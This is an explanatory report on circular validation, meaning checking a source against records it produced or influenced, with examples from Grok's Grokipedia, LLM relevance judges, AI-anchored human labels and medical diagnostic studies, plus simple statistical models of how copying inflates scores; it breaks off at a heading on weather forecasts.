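# Circular validation: when a trusted source shapes the records used to check it

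## What circular validation is

Circular validation means judging a source by a record that the source produced or influenced. A reader does this when checking a chatbot's answer against an encyclopedia article that the same chatbot wrote. This can happen with Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, because xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes the articles. Suppose a reader asks Grok whether the American journalist Bill Adair ever won an award from Manhattan College, and Grok answers yes. The reader then finds the award in Adair's Grokipedia article, under a label reading "fact-checked by Grok", and trusts Grok a little more.

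The conversation is imaginary, but the entry was real, and Adair never won the award. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, including this one.

Five terms describe what the reader did. Grok is the source, meaning the person, institution or AI system whose accuracy is in question. The claim is that Adair won the award. The record is whatever someone compares the source's claims with, in this case the Grokipedia article. A record can also be a benchmark, an archive or a set of measurements. The comparison is looking up the award. The result changes Grok's reputation, which is how accurate people believe it to be, insofar as they learn this from its agreement with a record.

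Grok is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It writes its answers by making these predictions repeatedly. The text and other examples it learned from are its training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers, which developers use to score and compare models. Often, one group of people compiles the test data and another builds the models. Hagmann and Riezler (2021) observe in *False perfection in machine prediction* that model builders can then concentrate on improving the score without asking where the data came from.

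### What makes a check independent

A comparison tests Grok only if it could have shown Grok to be wrong. A check is independent if its errors are unrelated to those of the source being checked. Adair's memory of his own career is an independent check on Grok. He may misremember a date, but he is no more likely to be wrong where Grok is wrong, so when Grok invents an award, his memory contradicts it. Grokipedia is a poor check on the same claim because whatever led Grok to invent the award elsewhere can also lead it to include the award in Grokipedia.

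A review can be strict without being independent. Grok both proposes changes to Grokipedia and reviews proposed changes. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), a report in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that by early 2026 more than three-quarters of the proposals came from Grok. Grok rejected about a third of its own proposals, roughly the rate at which it rejected those from people. But the review could still pass any mistake that Grok makes both when proposing a change and when reviewing it.

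A check can also be independent without being accurate. Medical researchers measure a test's accuracy against a reference standard, a procedure whose results they treat as the truth. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that a flawed reference standard can make a test look less accurate if the two err on different patients, and more accurate if they err on the same ones. They cite a study that compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with a laboratory test for the virus, which can miss early infections. Whenever the laboratory test missed an infection that the scan detected, the scan's correct result was counted as a false positive. The scan's measured specificity, the share of uninfected people it correctly cleared, was 25%, which may have been too low for this reason. But a patient whose infection both tests missed would be counted as correctly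 cleared, so the scan's measured sensitivity, the share of infected people it detected, may have been too high at 97%.

### The definition

Circular validation occurs when someone treats a source's agreement with a record as evidence that the source is accurate, even though the source influenced the record or the comparison in a way that makes agreement more likely when the source is wrong. Influence without this effect does not make validation circular. For example, a surveyor who only types up a rival's measurements influences the record, but the typing does not bring those measurements any closer to the surveyor's own.

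Circular validation can happen without dishonesty or false records. Even if every Grokipedia article on a subject were correct, agreement with those articles would be weak evidence that Grok is accurate, because Grok would have agreed with them anyway. When judging a match, it helps to ask whether it would have occurred even if the source had been wrong.

The problem comes in degrees. One way to measure it is the copied share, *c*, which is the fraction of entries in the record that repeat the source's own answer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing search engines that uses the phrase "circular validation", describes the extreme case. If the top ten results of a standard ranking formula are defined as the relevant documents, the formula scores a perfect ten out of ten on every search. Here *c* is 1, and the formula would get the same score if it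 ranked documents at random.

Grokipedia lies somewhere below that extreme. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of the roughly 885,000 articles available at launch. They found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and those articles stayed very close to the originals. A fact that Wikipedia's human editors established can therefore contradict a wrong answer from Grok, but only if Grok leaves the fact in. It might not, because Grok goes through pages such as Wikipedia articles and determines what is true, partly true, false or missing, according to Musk (reported in Fortune, 2025). The 56% figure may also be out of date, since DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, put the encyclopedia at over 6 million articles by August 2026.

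### Four routes into the record

A source can write the entries, influence the people who write them, affect which claims anyone records or checks, or grade the comparison.

The simplest way for a source to shape the records is to write them. An employer who wants to check whether the night guard walked the midnight round looks in the patrol log, which the guard fills in. The same problem arises on a larger scale when someone checks Grok against Grokipedia, whose entries Grok writes. This is at least easy to spot while the entries still carry the source's name.

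A source's influence over other writers is harder to see because the record carries someone else's name. For example, a teacher might ask a colleague for a second opinion on an essay with the first grade already written at the top. The colleague is free to give a different grade, but it will probably be close to the first.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with language models. They hired people online to read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and to mark which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's model GPT-4, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure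 from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a list. The score for Meta's model Llama rose by about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen Llama's suggestions. People adopted most of the suggestions even when told that they came from AI.

Some of the rise may be real. The task was subjective, the labellers agreed with each other only moderately at best, and some suggestions may have pointed them to themes they had overlooked. So 0.47 is not GPT-4's true accuracy either. We cannot tell from the assisted labels how much of the gain came from better labelling and how much from deference. The suggestions also affected which themes were recorded. "Basing decisions on data", as a motive for vaccination, appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times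 in the assisted ones, so a health department reading the assisted set would have formed a different view of its public.

A source can also shape a record without putting anything false into it, by influencing what people record or check. Someone known for recommending good restaurants reminds friends of the successes, and nobody keeps a list of the failures. Medical researchers call one form of this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which would show whether a man has cancer, only when his PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Few men below the threshold have a biopsy, so the cancers that the blood test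 misses rarely enter the record.

Police work offers another example. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* points out that in two of three founding studies of officers' ability to recognise drug use, the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' evaluation. Those two studies therefore could not detect when an officer had passed someone under the influence. Pavlou and colleagues explain that checking only the positives raises a test's apparent sensitivity but lowers its apparent specificity, because all the false positives are found while most of the true negatives go uncounted.

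The remaining case is grading. A pupil who marks her own spelling test may use a correct answer key that she never touched, but she still decides what counts as a match. Dietz and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They took search systems that research teams had entered in a 2024 competition and reordered each system's results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge how relevant a document is to a query. Then they scored the reordered results twice, once with Umbrela and once with human assessors. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors. The human scores showed that the reordering had improved the results, but Umbrela's scores were far too high. After the reordering, Umbrela's ranking also disagreed with the human ranking on 18% of pairs of systems, more than twice as often as before.

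### Four notions that are easily confused with it

Circular validation is most similar to circular reporting, in which a claim seems to have several origins but has only one. Circular reporting misleads people about that claim, whereas circular validation misleads them about a source's track record. The first can happen without the second. For example, a newspaper may repeat a prankster's invention from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia may then cite the newspaper, without anyone gaining a better reputation for accuracy.

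In other cases, the same text can lead readers into both mistakes. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's article on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt supports one sentence with a link to a conversation on X in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok produced both the article and the conversation, so the citation only looks like outside support. A reader who believes the sentence because it has a footnote has fallen for circular reporting, while one who counts the match between Grok and Grokipedia as evidence in Grok's favour has committed circular validation. Tracing the footnote corrects only the first mistake. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 such links, very few for an encyclopedia of that size, and removing them all would barely change how far Grokipedia depends on Grok.

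A self-fulfilling prediction changes events, not just the record of them. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, and frightened depositors withdraw their money and cause it to fail, the newspapers that report the failure are correct. The analyst may deserve no credit for foresight, but the prediction came true. If the analyst instead persuaded an archivist to list a healthy bank as failed, the record would match the prediction but would not be evidence of the bank's condition.

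Some cases are one or the other depending on the claim. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting faults in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as failed if surgeons decided to operate, and the surgeons had seen the scans when they decided. A worrying scan makes surgery more likely, so it helps make a prediction of surgery true. It doesn't affect whether the shunt is blocked, only whether the study records it as failed. The study was about faults in the shunt, so its validation was circular. Pavlou and colleagues still consider the choice of standard reasonable, because no independent one was available.

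Some sources are right by definition. When a baseball game's official scorer rules a play a hit, it goes into the statistics as a hit. Comparing the scorer's rulings with those statistics is pointless, but nobody mistakes the perfect match for evidence of skill. Checking whether the scorer applies the rules well requires other evidence, such as video of the play.

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's time standard, is a harder case. Panfilo's *UTC and UTCr algorithms* explains that the calculation starts from a weighted average of about 420 atomic clocks in 85 laboratories. UTC defines civil time, so nobody can show that it gives the wrong time of day. A single clock can be wrong, but a laboratory that checks one of these clocks against UTC is partly comparing the clock with itself. The steadier a clock appears, the more weight it receives, and a heavily weighted clock pulls the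 average towards its own reading and so appears steadier still. To limit this feedback, no clock may carry more than six times an equal share of the weight, which with 420 clocks is about 1.4% of the total. A laboratory with many clocks can carry much more, and those of the US Naval Observatory carried almost 15% of the weight in July 2025.

The length of UTC's second can also be wrong, so timekeepers check it against about 26 frequency standards, devices that reproduce the official second directly. Panfilo judges the stability of the clock average by comparing it with a more refined time scale. That scale is built partly from the same average, and the two are strictly correlated over short intervals, so Panfilo relies on the comparison only over longer periods.

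Benchmark leakage is the reverse of circular validation, because the record used for checking influences the source. With a language model, this usually means that the test questions and answers were in its training data. In circular validation, the source influences the record, as when a student writes the answer key to their own exam. The scores look equally impressive in both cases, but the remedies differ. Testing the model on new questions it has never seen fixes leakage, but it doesn't fix circularity if the same model helps write or grade those questions.

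Hagmann and Riezler's main example falls between the two. Doctors define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by a score computed from measurements such as creatinine and urine output. Hagmann and Riezler cite a review of 22 studies on programs meant to predict sepsis. Nearly all of the studies used such a definition to decide which patients had it, and the patient data in common use contain the measurements that go into the score. A program with access to them can rebuild the definition and look almost perfect. Hagmann and Riezler demonstrated this for the liver and kidney parts of the score, where the program reproduced the scoring rule exactly and all other patient data proved irrelevant. They call the result circular, but it is closer to leakage, because the program had no influence on any patient's diagnosis and received the ingredients of the answer through its inputs.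 The near-perfect predictions fail when some of those measurements are missing, as they often are at a real bedside.

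## How a copied record distorts a track record

When a record repeats a source's answers, the source scores higher against that record, and sources that make more mistakes gain more. A small model, created for this report with invented numbers, illustrates the size of the effect.

Suppose a source answers a long list of yes/no questions and is right with probability *a*. A checker compares each answer with a record. A fraction *c* of the entries, the copied share, repeat the source's answer. People who never saw that answer wrote the other entries, which are right with probability *r*. A copied entry always matches the source. An independent entry matches if both are right, which has probability *ar*, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The expected share of matches, *A*, is therefore

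*A* = *c* + (1 − *c*)[*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)].

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) describes copying between data sources in the same way, and its equations reduce to this formula when each question has one possible wrong answer.

If the source's accuracy rises by one percentage point, its score rises by (1 − *c*)(2*r* − 1) points. The factor 2*r* − 1 reflects the record's own mistakes. With *r* = 0.95 it is 0.9, so a record with no copying shows 90% of any improvement. The factor 1 − *c* reflects copying. If *c* is also 0.9, a source that becomes ten points more accurate gains only 0.9 points in its score.

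The table applies the formula to two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Each is checked against a record that copies from it, and *r* is 0.95 throughout.

| Copied share *c* | Score of the 0.9 source | Score of the 0.6 source | Checks needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.795 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 248 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no number suffices |

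The last column assumes that the checker knows each source's expected score and has to decide which source is answering. The checker accepts a 5% risk of mistaking the weaker source for the better one and wants an 80% chance of recognising the better one. The figures come from the normal approximation.

At *c* = 0.9, only one entry in ten can contradict the source, so it takes about 170 checks to make 17 useful comparisons. The checker needs 248 checks because the copied entries are unlabeled, which makes their matches indistinguishable from matches with independent entries. At *c* = 0.99, the checker needs about 2,560.

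### One score, many explanations

A checker who knows *r*, and knows that nobody copied, can calculate the accuracy from the score: *a* = (*A* − 1 + *r*)/(2*r* − 1). If *r* is 0.95, a score of 0.86 gives an accuracy of 0.9. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, derived a fuller version of this correction for medicine, which also allows for disagreement among the experts who read the results. Their correction assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, the test's errors are unrelated to the reference's errors.

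Copying breaks that assumption, and it can't be detected from the score alone. A source with an accuracy of only 0.6 also scores 0.86 if about 66% of the record copies it, and the correction would then put its accuracy at 0.9. More checks would only measure the 0.86 more precisely. Similarly, a score of 0.93 could come from a source that is right 98% of the time with no copying in the record, one that is right 90% of the time with half the record copied, or one that is right 50% of the time with 86% of the record copied.

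The same difficulty arises when people evaluate an AI judge, a model that grades the answers of other models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if evaluators treat human labels as the truth, the judge's measured error rates show how often it disagrees with the human annotator. Evaluators can correct for this if they know how often the annotator errs and if the annotator's errors are unrelated to the judge's. Labels from people who have seen the model's suggestions, like those Schroeder and colleagues collected, would probably not meet the second condition.

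A score that equals a source's true accuracy is not evidence that the record is free of errors, because theefects of different errors can cancel. Mistakes in the record that are unrelated to the source's own lower its score, and mistakes the two share raise it. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives formulas that include both effects. In the copying model, they cancel when *c* is about 0.29 for the source with a true accuracy of 0.9, so it scores exactly 0.9.

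### How a better rival falls behind

If a record copies only one of two sources, checking both against it can make the worse source look better.

Suppose a record copies some of its entries from the 0.6 source, and a rival that nobody copies has an accuracy of 0.9. The rival still scores 0.86 against the independent entries, but only 0.58 against the copied ones, because it contradicts most of the weaker source's mistakes and each contradiction counts as an error. The rival's overall score is therefore 0.86 − 0.28*c*, while the copied source's is 0.59 + 0.41*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.39. Above that, the worse source scores higher, and at *c* = 0.5 it leads by 0.795 to 0.72.

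At the crossing point, 81% of the record's entries are still correct, so a reader who spot-checked it might think it reliable. The threshold of 0.39 is high because the two sources differ so much in accuracy. If the copied source had an accuracy of 0.85, it would overtake the rival once *c* passed 0.17, and at 0.88 the threshold would fall to about 0.08. A small amount of copying can therefore change which of two good sources scores higher, even if it would not change the result between a good source and a bad one.

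Researchers who build parsers, programs that label the grammatical structure of sentences, often create their answer key by having people correct a parser's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that scoring parsers against such a key overrates the parser whose output was corrected, relative to other parsers.

Copying can have the same effect when the record is a majority vote. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), an earlier paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives an example in which five data sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five and the third about only two, but the fourth and fifth sources copy the third, one of them with an error. As a result, the majority answer always matches the third source's. Scored against the majority, the third source gets five out of five and the first gets two.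 A system that trusts sources according to their scores would then give the third source's errors more weight.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes detecting copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two accurate sources will agree on many true answers without any copying, but if a question has many possible wrong answers, two independent sources will rarely give the same one. Shared mistakes are much weaker evidence of copying when the claims are yes/no, because two sources that are both wrong always agree. The paper acknowledges that the method is also circular, because spotting shared mistakes seems to require knowing the truth, and finding the truth requires knowing who copied. It therefore proposes estimating both in turn until the estimates settle. This can work when there are enough independent sources to outweigh the copies, but not when a checker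 has only one source and one record.

### Estimating accuracy without the truth

Medical statisticians face a similar problem because they often have to judge a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that statisticians can sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests from the results of both.

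Their argument is based on counting independent results and unknowns. If everyone in one group takes both tests, the results fall into four cells: both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement. Because the group's size is fixed, only three of the four counts are independent. Three numbers can't determine the five unknowns, which are how common the disease is and each test's rates of false positives and false negatives. A second group, in which the disease is more or less common, supplies three more numbers but adds only one unknown, its own disease rate, so there are now six numbers for six unknowns.

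There is also a second solution, in which the sick and the healthy are swapped and each test is wrong as often as it was right in the first. To rule it out, the analyst has to assume that the established test does better than guessing. The method also needs two stronger assumptions, that each test has the same error rates in both groups tested and that the tests' errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy.

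Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This close agreement is a little surprising, because Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were both skin tests on the arm.

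A checker could apply the Hui-Walter method to a source and a record by choosing two subjects, one in which 80% of the claims are true and another in which 20% are. Suppose the source is right 90% of the time, half the record copies it, and the record is right 92.5% of the time. The Hui-Walter equations then give estimates of 95% for the source and 98% for the record. These estimates reproduce all the observed frequencies exactly, so nothing in the data shows that they are wrong. If the whole record copies the source, the estimates are 100% for both, however bad the source is. Sometimes an impossible estimate reveals the error. If the source is right only 60% of the time and half the record copies it, the estimate for the record is 114%.

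It fails because dependence adds unknowns. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) describes the dependence between two tests with two covariances, one among the sick and one among the healthy. Each measures how far the results move together beyond what the disease explains. In the copying model, each covariance equals *ca*(1 − *a*). Adding them brings the total to eight unknowns, with still only six numbers to estimate them from.

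Dendukuri and Joseph give an example in which the results of two tests don't determine the infection rate, even before considering dependence between the tests. Among 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, a stool examination found the parasite *Strongyloides* in 40 people, and a blood test found signs of it in 125. The infection rate was 25% if the stool examination was perfect and 77% if the blood test was perfect, but the results would also fit if everyone was infected. Classical methods that allow for dependence need at least four tests. With fewer, the answer depends on the analyst's prior assumptions, even with unlimited data.

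Adding tests may not solve the problem either. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) warn in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that having as many observed numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of work by the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd, estimates depend on which pattern of dependence the analyst assumes, but the data can almost never show which pattern is right.

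These errors also tend to make tests look more accurate than they are. Methods of this kind, called latent class models, treat the truth as a hidden category and infer it from the pattern of results. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains that, under widely applicable conditions, these models in effect choose the hidden category that makes the tests' error rates as small as possible. Spencer cites three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true hearing status was known. Measured against that status, the tests wrongly flagged 40%, 36% and 54% of people with normal hearing. The latent class estimates of those rates were 13%, 13% and 31%.

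*Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) found an effect similar to the rank reversal in a study of three tests. When two of the tests share errors, both look more accurate than they are, and the independent third test looks less accurate. The method marks down the third test for disagreeing with the other two, much as checking against the copied record marks down the better rival.

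More flexible models can do better. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) simulated data with several patterns of dependence. The model that assumed independence did badly on most of the dependent patterns, while one that allowed each pair of tests its own correlation performed best overall. Cerullo and colleagues recommend giving that model sensible limits on the correlations, which have to come from outside the data. To set them for a source and its record, an analyst needs to know something about how the record was written. Checking a small share of cases against the truth also helps a lot, according to the same summary of Albert and Dodd's work.

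### What changes when the assumptions fail

The copying model assumes that correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be copied, that all claims are equally hard, and that errors in the independent entries are unrelated to the source's errors. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and some violations matter much more than others.

To model selective copying, let *a* be the source's accuracy, *p* the chance that an entry matches the source when the source is right, and *q* the chance that it matches when the source is wrong. The score is *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*, so it reflects accuracy only to the extent that *p* exceeds *q*. Random copying pushes both *p* and *q* towards 1, which narrows the gap between them.

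Copying does much less harm when it favours correct claims. Suppose editors copy half of the source's correct answers but only a tenth of its wrong ones, and find the remaining answers independently. The 0.9 and 0.6 sources then score 0.89 and 0.64, almost as far apart as with a clean record. If the editors copy selectively from only the 0.6 source, the uncopied 0.9 source still scores well above it, 0.84 to 0.64. Editors who filter what they copy act as a partly independent check. But this depends on them recognising the source's errors, and the people in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment accepted most of what the models suggested.

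A record may also copy a source's mistakes more often than its correct answers. An editor who looks for other accounts of an invented award may find nothing to contradict it, whereas a real award may have independent coverage. In the extreme case, the record repeats all of the source's wrong answers and takes its other entries from independent writers. The source with accuracy 0.9 then scores 0.955, while the one with accuracy 0.6 scores 0.97 because it makes more mistakes for the record to repeat.

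Differences in difficulty usually matter less by themselves. Suppose half the claims are easy and half are hard. The 0.9 source is right on all of the easy claims and 80% of the hard ones, while the independent entries are right on 100% and 90%. The source and the record now tend to be wrong on the same claims, but with no copying, this raises the source's score only from 0.86 to 0.87. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) similarly found, in simulations of medical tests, that ignoring a patient characteristic that affected both tests usually caused little bias, even if its effect was moderate.

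Copying becomes a problem when it concentrates on the hard claims, which seems likely because few other people can answer them. If editors copy every hard entry and no easy ones, the 0.9 source scores 100%, because all of its mistakes are in the half of the record copied from it.

Difficulty also undermines the Hui-Walter method, which assumes that error rates stay the same from group to group. Spencer describes an attempt to apply it to 411 burglary and car-theft trials, using the jury's verdict and the verdict the judge reported. The estimated rate at which judges convicted innocent defendants was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Spencer doubts that the error rates were constant, because cases differ in the strength of their evidence. The judge and jury also saw the same trial, so misleading evidence could have fooled both. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026)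 concludes that an AI judge's error rates measured on one AI agent cannot in general be applied to another, because they can depend on the sequence of steps the judge reads.

Shared errors are the most serious failure, because they can look like copying where there is none. Suppose nobody has copied the 0.9 source, but the source also gets wrong every claim that the record gets wrong, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated textbook. The source then scores 0.95, as it would if 64% of the record were copied from it and the remaining errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of inflation when one model's answers were used as the answer key for another's.

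A rival that shares the source's errors also scores higher when records are copied from the source. In the parser study, automatic tools generally scored better against the machine-drafted answer key than against one that people had made from scratch, although the parser that produced the draft gained most. Such a rival would fall behind only at a higher copied share than the model predicts, but both scores would be inflated even below that share.

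## Medical tests and weather forecasts checked against their own results

In medicine, circular validation can take the form of incorporation bias, where the test being studied is part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues note that this often happens when the standard is a doctor's judgement, because the doctor has usually seen the test result before making a diagnosis, as the surgeons in the shunt study had.

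An independent but inaccurate standard usually makes a test look worse than it is, whereas incorporation usually makes it look better.

### Two tests and a thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 people take two tests, T and U, and 200 of them have the disease. T has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, so it detects 70% of the sick and correctly clears 90% of the healthy. U is better, at 0.80 and 0.95. The tests' errors are unrelated among the sick and among the healthy. The expected results are:

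| Test results | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 112 | 4 | 116 |
| Only T positive | 28 | 76 | 104 |
| Only U positive | 48 | 36 | 84 |
| Both negative | 12 | 684 | 696 |

A researcher evaluating T can't see the middle two columns, but could treat U as the truth. T then appears to have a sensitivity of 0.58 (116 of the 200 people U flags) and a specificity of 0.87 (696 of the 800 people U clears). Both figures are too low because this comparison counts some of U's mistakes as T's. For example, T correctly clears 36 of the 40 healthy people U flags, but each of those results counts as a missed case.

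Another option is to count anyone who is positive on either test as sick, since U alone misses some cases. T now appears to have a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 1.00. T wrongly flagged 80 healthy people, but the new standard counts all of them as sick, so T cannot produce a false positive. In the copying model's terms, the standard copies every positive result from T and uses U's result for everyone else.

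The perfect specificity does not depend on how good T is. If the researcher replaced T with a coin toss and counted heads as positive, about 500 people would test positive, and 600 would be classified as sick under the standard. The coin would have an apparent sensitivity of 0.83, higher than T's, and a specificity of 1.00, the same as T's.

The rule for combining the tests determines which figure goes wrong:

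| Standard used to judge T | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True disease status | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| U positive | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| T or U positive | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| T and U both positive | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Pavlou and colleagues describe incorporation bias as raising both sensitivity and specificity. That is a fair general warning, but when the standard requires both tests to be positive, T's specificity comes out slightly too low, because the 28 sick people whom T correctly detects and U misses count as false alarms.

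### Where tests have entered their own standard

Researchers often include a test in the standard used to check it because they have no better standard. In newborns with sepsis, for instance, a blood culture can miss the infection if the sample is too small or the baby has already had antibiotics, so doctors also consider symptoms and other blood tests.

Chiesa, Pacifico and colleagues (2015), in *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, reviewed 18 studies of one such blood test, which measures procalcitonin, a substance that rises during bacterial infection. In 10 of the 18, the reference standard included the test that procalcitonin was compared with, such as the older C-reactive protein test. This overlap favours the older test and could make a better new test look worse. In the example above, if T alone were the standard, T would score perfectly and the better test, U, would appear to have a sensitivity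 of only 0.53 and a specificity of 0.89. The effect in the sepsis studies should be smaller, because their standards also included other evidence. The reported sensitivity of procalcitonin ranged from 47% to 100%, but the studies also differed in their thresholds, patients and timing, so it is hard to say how much of that range comes from the standards.

A test can also influence a standard that does not formally include it. Someone who knows that an ultrasound scan was positive may search the follow-up X-ray more carefully for signs of disease. Hiding the first result from the person who reads the second test prevents this, but only 2 of the 18 sepsis studies reported whether they had done so.

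The founding studies of police drug recognition had a more complicated problem. Specialist American officers start with a driver who has failed a field sobriety test, a short set of physical tasks. They rule out alcohol and illness as the cause, then name the type of drug they suspect. Under the theory behind the method, a laboratory finding of a drug of that type confirms that the driver was impaired.

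Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, notes that a laboratory can detect some drugs long after their effects have worn off, so the evidence that a driver was impaired comes from the sobriety test, which is also part of the evaluation the studies were meant to check. None of the three studies measured driving ability, or physical or mental impairment, in any other way, or accounted for how often unimpaired people fail the sobriety test. Kane assessed the studies alone, and a second reviewer might have classified some of their faults differently, but the circularity follows from their basic design.

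One of the studies reported that when officers said a driver had taken drugs other than alcohol, they were right 94% of the time. This figure is uninformative for the separate reason that the officers said this about all 173 drivers in the sample, 162 of whom had taken drugs. Kane calculates that officers deciding by coin toss would also have been right 94% of the time when they said yes.

A review of tongue diagnosis found incorporation bias that may affect a whole field. Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine examine stroke patients' tongues to help classify them by syndrome, which then guides treatment. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, reviewed ten studies with 3,437 participants, all from mainland China. The studies assigned syndromes using official criteria that included the tongue signs being tested,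 or did not clearly exclude them. One group of signs had a specificity of 0.97 across three studies, which Huang and colleagues suggest may partly reflect the criteria's emphasis on a pale or swollen tongue. They treat all the estimates as measures of agreement with the existing classification, and conclude that no statistical adjustment can make up for the lack of independence between the signs and the criteria.

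Four of the ten studies used AI or other image analysis. One program sorted patients into eight syndromes from pictures of their tongues and matched the recorded syndrome 97% of the time. If doctors had used the tongue to diagnose the syndrome, the program may have learned only to reproduce their rule. Leakage may also have inflated the score, because the researchers made several altered copies of the images and did not report keeping each patient's copies together when they split the data into training and test sets.

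Huang and colleagues propose that a panel of experts classify patients without knowing the tongue sign under study, using criteria that exclude it. This would remove the incorporation bias, but the panel would still rely on the tradition's other signs. A good result would therefore show that the tongue sign agrees with those other signs, not that the syndromes predict how patients recover.

### When the test and the standard read the same image

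The standard used to check a test can be separate from the test and still miss the same things. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and dentists look on X-rays for the bone damage it causes. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI programs that detect it. In 33 of them, the standard was a person's reading of the same image that the program had analysed, and in another the standard's origin could not be determined. Only eight used an independent standard, such as a three-dimensional scan to check a flat X-ray.

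Alkhattab and Bokhary avoid calling this incorporation bias because they found no study in which a program's output had influenced the human labels. The program and the reader make the same error because both miss lesions that don't show up on the image, much as two sources might repeat a mistake from the same outdated textbook. Hiding the program's output from the reader prevents incorporation bias but not this shared error, so the standard has to come from information that the program did not use.

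X-rays miss a lot of this disease. In a study of human cadavers, in which researchers examined the tissue itself, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 when judged against readers who find 27% of the real cases. If its answers depend on the disease only through what such readers see, it detects 90% of the cases they found and flags 2% of those they missed. Its sensitivity to the disease is therefore

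0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26.

Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario, not a correction. A program that notices features people overlook would do better than 0.26, while one that shares more of the readers' blind spots would do slightly worse. Scoring a real program only against the readers can't show which kind it is, no matter how much data is used.

An outside measurement can show whether a program does better or worse than people. One commercial product detected 92.3% of cases when the standard was two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another study, specialists used three-dimensional scans to establish which teeth were affected, without seeing the program's results. Products from the same family detected 47.9% of those cases, while clinicians detected 65.3%. The 92.3% figure couldn't have revealed that the program did worse than people. The gap of 44 percentage points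 between the two studies can't be attributed to the standard alone, because the first covered only 60 teeth and the second 339, and they differed in their patients and conditions.

### How a forecast enters the weather record

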